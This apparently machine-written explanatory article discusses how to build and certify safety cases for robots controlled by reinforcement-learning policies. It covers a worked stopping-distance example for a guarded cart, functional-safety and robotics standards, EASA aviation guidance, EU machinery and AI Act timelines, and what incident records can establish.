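In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) present SAFE-RL, a framework of goals and questions that developers answer about their own system. They demonstrate it on two applications that use small drones and one that uses small ground vehicles, although the abstract describes all three as aerial.

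A ground vehicle can usually stop when its policy fails, so its safety case can rely heavily on a dependable stop command. A drone falls if its motors stop, so its safety case needs evidence about a fallback controller, a safe landing, or the absence of people below. The three demonstrations show that developers can apply SAFE-RL, but not that it makes a system safer.

### A short safety case for the cart

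Suppose the top claim is that the cart will not hit the wall at speeds up to 4 m/s on a level, dry track. A learned policy drives the cart, and a separate filter brakes when necessary.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operating domain is complete | Hazard analysis of the track | Nobody later adds a slope or a second vehicle |
| The brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s² | A brake test at the start of each run | The brakes do not fade during the run |
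| Measurements are accurate to 0.2 m and 0.1 m/s | Comparison with an external tracking system | Errors in use resemble those in the test |
| The brakes respond within 0.1 s | Timing tests on the cart's own computer | The tests included the slowest case |
| The filter always brakes early enough | A formal proof | The model and the values above are correct |
| The policy rarely triggers the filter | Simulated runs, then trials on the track | Conditions in use match the trials, and nobody retrains the policy |
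| The cart stops if it leaves its operating domain | Tests of a runtime monitor | The monitor measures whatever has changed |

Engineers can't check the rows one at a time and add up the safety margins. At a measured 4 m/s, a cart with exact sensors, good brakes and no delay can wait until the 6 m mark to brake. Sensor errors alone move this point to 5.6 m, the delay alone to 5.18 m, and worn brakes alone to 4.67 m. Adding the three corrections moves it to 3.44 m.

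That is still too late, because the worn brakes also have to remove the extra speed that the other two effects allow. The real speed may be 4.1 m/s, and the policy can add another 0.2 m/s during the delay. The distance needed is then

$$0.2 + 0.42 + \frac{4.3^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 6.78 \text{ m},$$

where 0.2 m is the position error and 0.42 m is the distance travelled during the delay. The cart must therefore start braking at 3.22 m. If it waited until 3.44 m, it could hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s, even though each separate calculation was correct.

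### Why functional-safety standards fit learned policies badly

Functional safety is the engineering of protective functions, such as emergency stops, that must work when a hazard arises. Engineers identify each hazard, assign a function to control it, and limit how often that function may fail dangerously. Under the general standard, IEC 61508, a function in frequent or continuous use at level 2 of four must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers must also trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and analyse the known ways the parts can fail.

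The cart's braking rule suits this process because an inspector can find the stopping-distance formula in the code, test it at its boundary, and list failures such as a stuck sensor or a worn brake. In a policy with 130,000 weights, no particular weight implements "stop before the wall", and retraining can change every weight. The policy may also fail on combinations of inputs that nobody has listed. Testing can't easily make up for this, because demonstrating such a low failure rate requires millions of failure-free hours.

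A 2017 analysis of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, proposed changes to accommodate machine learning (cited in Imrie et al.).

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and using AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

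Its planned successor is a series of technical specifications numbered TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the guidance in Part 2 again includes conventional protection around a system that uses AI, and also considers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

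### Certifying the guard instead of the policy

Engineers usually keep the policy out of the safety function so that they don't have to certify it. Instead, they certify a conventional guard, such as the cart's braking filter, and assume that any command from the policy could be wrong.

The policy can still affect the accident rate. Suppose the guard fails to act in one out of every 1,000 cases in which the cart needs it. If the policy creates ten such cases a day, the cart will have an accident about once every 100 days on average. If it creates one a year, the rate falls to about one accident every 1,000 years. A safety case that relies on the lower rate therefore needs evidence about the policy as well as the guard.

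A stronger objection concerns machines that stay safe only through continuous, skilled control. The standard way to protect people from an industrial machine is to stop it, if necessary by cutting its power. But a walking robot may fall on someone if its power is cut. If only the learned policy can keep the robot upright, that policy is part of what protects people nearby, regardless of how engineers classify it.

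One partial answer is a conventional guard that keeps everyone out of the area where a falling robot could hit them. For a robot 1.7 m tall, that area extends about 1.7 m, or further if the robot is moving. A guard works in a fenced factory, but not for a robot that helps someone out of bed. Another partial answer is to have a simpler balancing controller take over, if engineers can show which states it can recover from.

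The objection doesn't apply to every hazard of such a robot. A guard can limit the force of the robot's hand even if it can't control walking. A safety case can therefore use conventional guards for the arms but may still need direct evidence about the policy that keeps the robot upright.

### Standards for industrial and walking robots

ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-1:2025) sets requirements for the design of industrial robots. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because the hazards also depend on the tool, the task and the surroundings. The standard excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public.

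BSI describes a gap in the standards for walking robots in factories. The ISO 10218 standards do not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes machines that have to balance themselves, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, does not cover industrial workplaces.

A new draft standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is meant to fill this gap. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which makes an emergency stop hazardous. The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A later part will cover the safety of complete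 applications.

ISO's committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, a page from the robot-component supplier Novanta. That timetable would put publication in about mid-2028.

For robots outside industry, ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482. A new edition of that standard was in the final approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The new edition's requirements account for physical contact between people and robots.

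### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems cooperate with people, and EASA describes them as taking decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems provide advanced automation, possibly with no person present. Issue 02 of EASA's guidance covers Levels 1 and 2.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 02. The first proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

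In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August. As guidance, it doesn't have the force of a rule.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's personal blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains that engineers can't trace a network's output to a written rule, so they show instead that the network was operating within its declared domain. EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability. It is a weak substitute if the declared domain omits a condition that matters, such as the heating power in the DIII-D plasma experiment.

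The US Federal Aviation Administration first studies individual applications to establish what evidence each use needs, and expects broader standards to follow.

### European machinery and AI law

Learned robot controllers in the European Union can fall under two laws. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines and is due to apply from January 2027. The AI Act adds duties such as risk management and record-keeping for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended both laws and postponed the high-risk duties because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready.

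| Date | What begins to apply |
| --- | --- |
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The amendment also removes most of the AI Act's direct duties for machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection to another law. The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation from the French occupational-safety organisation Eurogip, adds that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under each law. Unless the Commission adds the AI requirements early, the Machinery Regulation will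 apply for about a year and a half without them.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component still matters for machines, because the new machinery requirements will use the Act's classification. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

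This closely matches the argument about guards. A policy that keeps a heavy humanoid upright near people seems to be a safety component, even if its developers describe its task as walking, because its failure could injure someone. A policy that only saves steam in a distillation column does not seem to be one, provided its failure endangers nobody. The cart is harder to classify because its policy can issue a dangerous command, but a working guard prevents the collision. The answer may depend on whether the assessor considers the policy alone or with its guard.

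The postponed duties apply to AI systems already on the market only after their design changes significantly. Manufacturers who regularly retrain their policies will have to judge whether new weights count as such a change.

### What incident records can establish

An accident report is useful for testing a safety case only if it identifies what went wrong. "The robot moved unexpectedly" could describe a fault in a learned policy, a conventional controller or a sensor, or an installation error. To attribute an injury to a learned controller, investigators need to know which version was running, what inputs it received, what commands it issued and whether a guard intervened.

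In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. These findings concern perception, supervision and the lack of backup braking, and are not evidence that a policy trained by reinforcement learning caused the death.

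Even a complete count of injuries would not give a failure rate without the number of hours the robots worked. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and were forecast to ship around 82,000 in 2026. If each robot worked 1,000 hours a year and injured someone once per million hours, 2,500 robots would cause two or three injuries a year and 82,000 would cause 82. Reported injuries could therefore rise simply because more robots were in use.

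The planned European machinery requirements should improve these records, because the Commission has to reflect in them the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. If manufacturers log the policy version and every intervention by the guard, investigators can distinguish failures of the policy from failures of the machinery around it.
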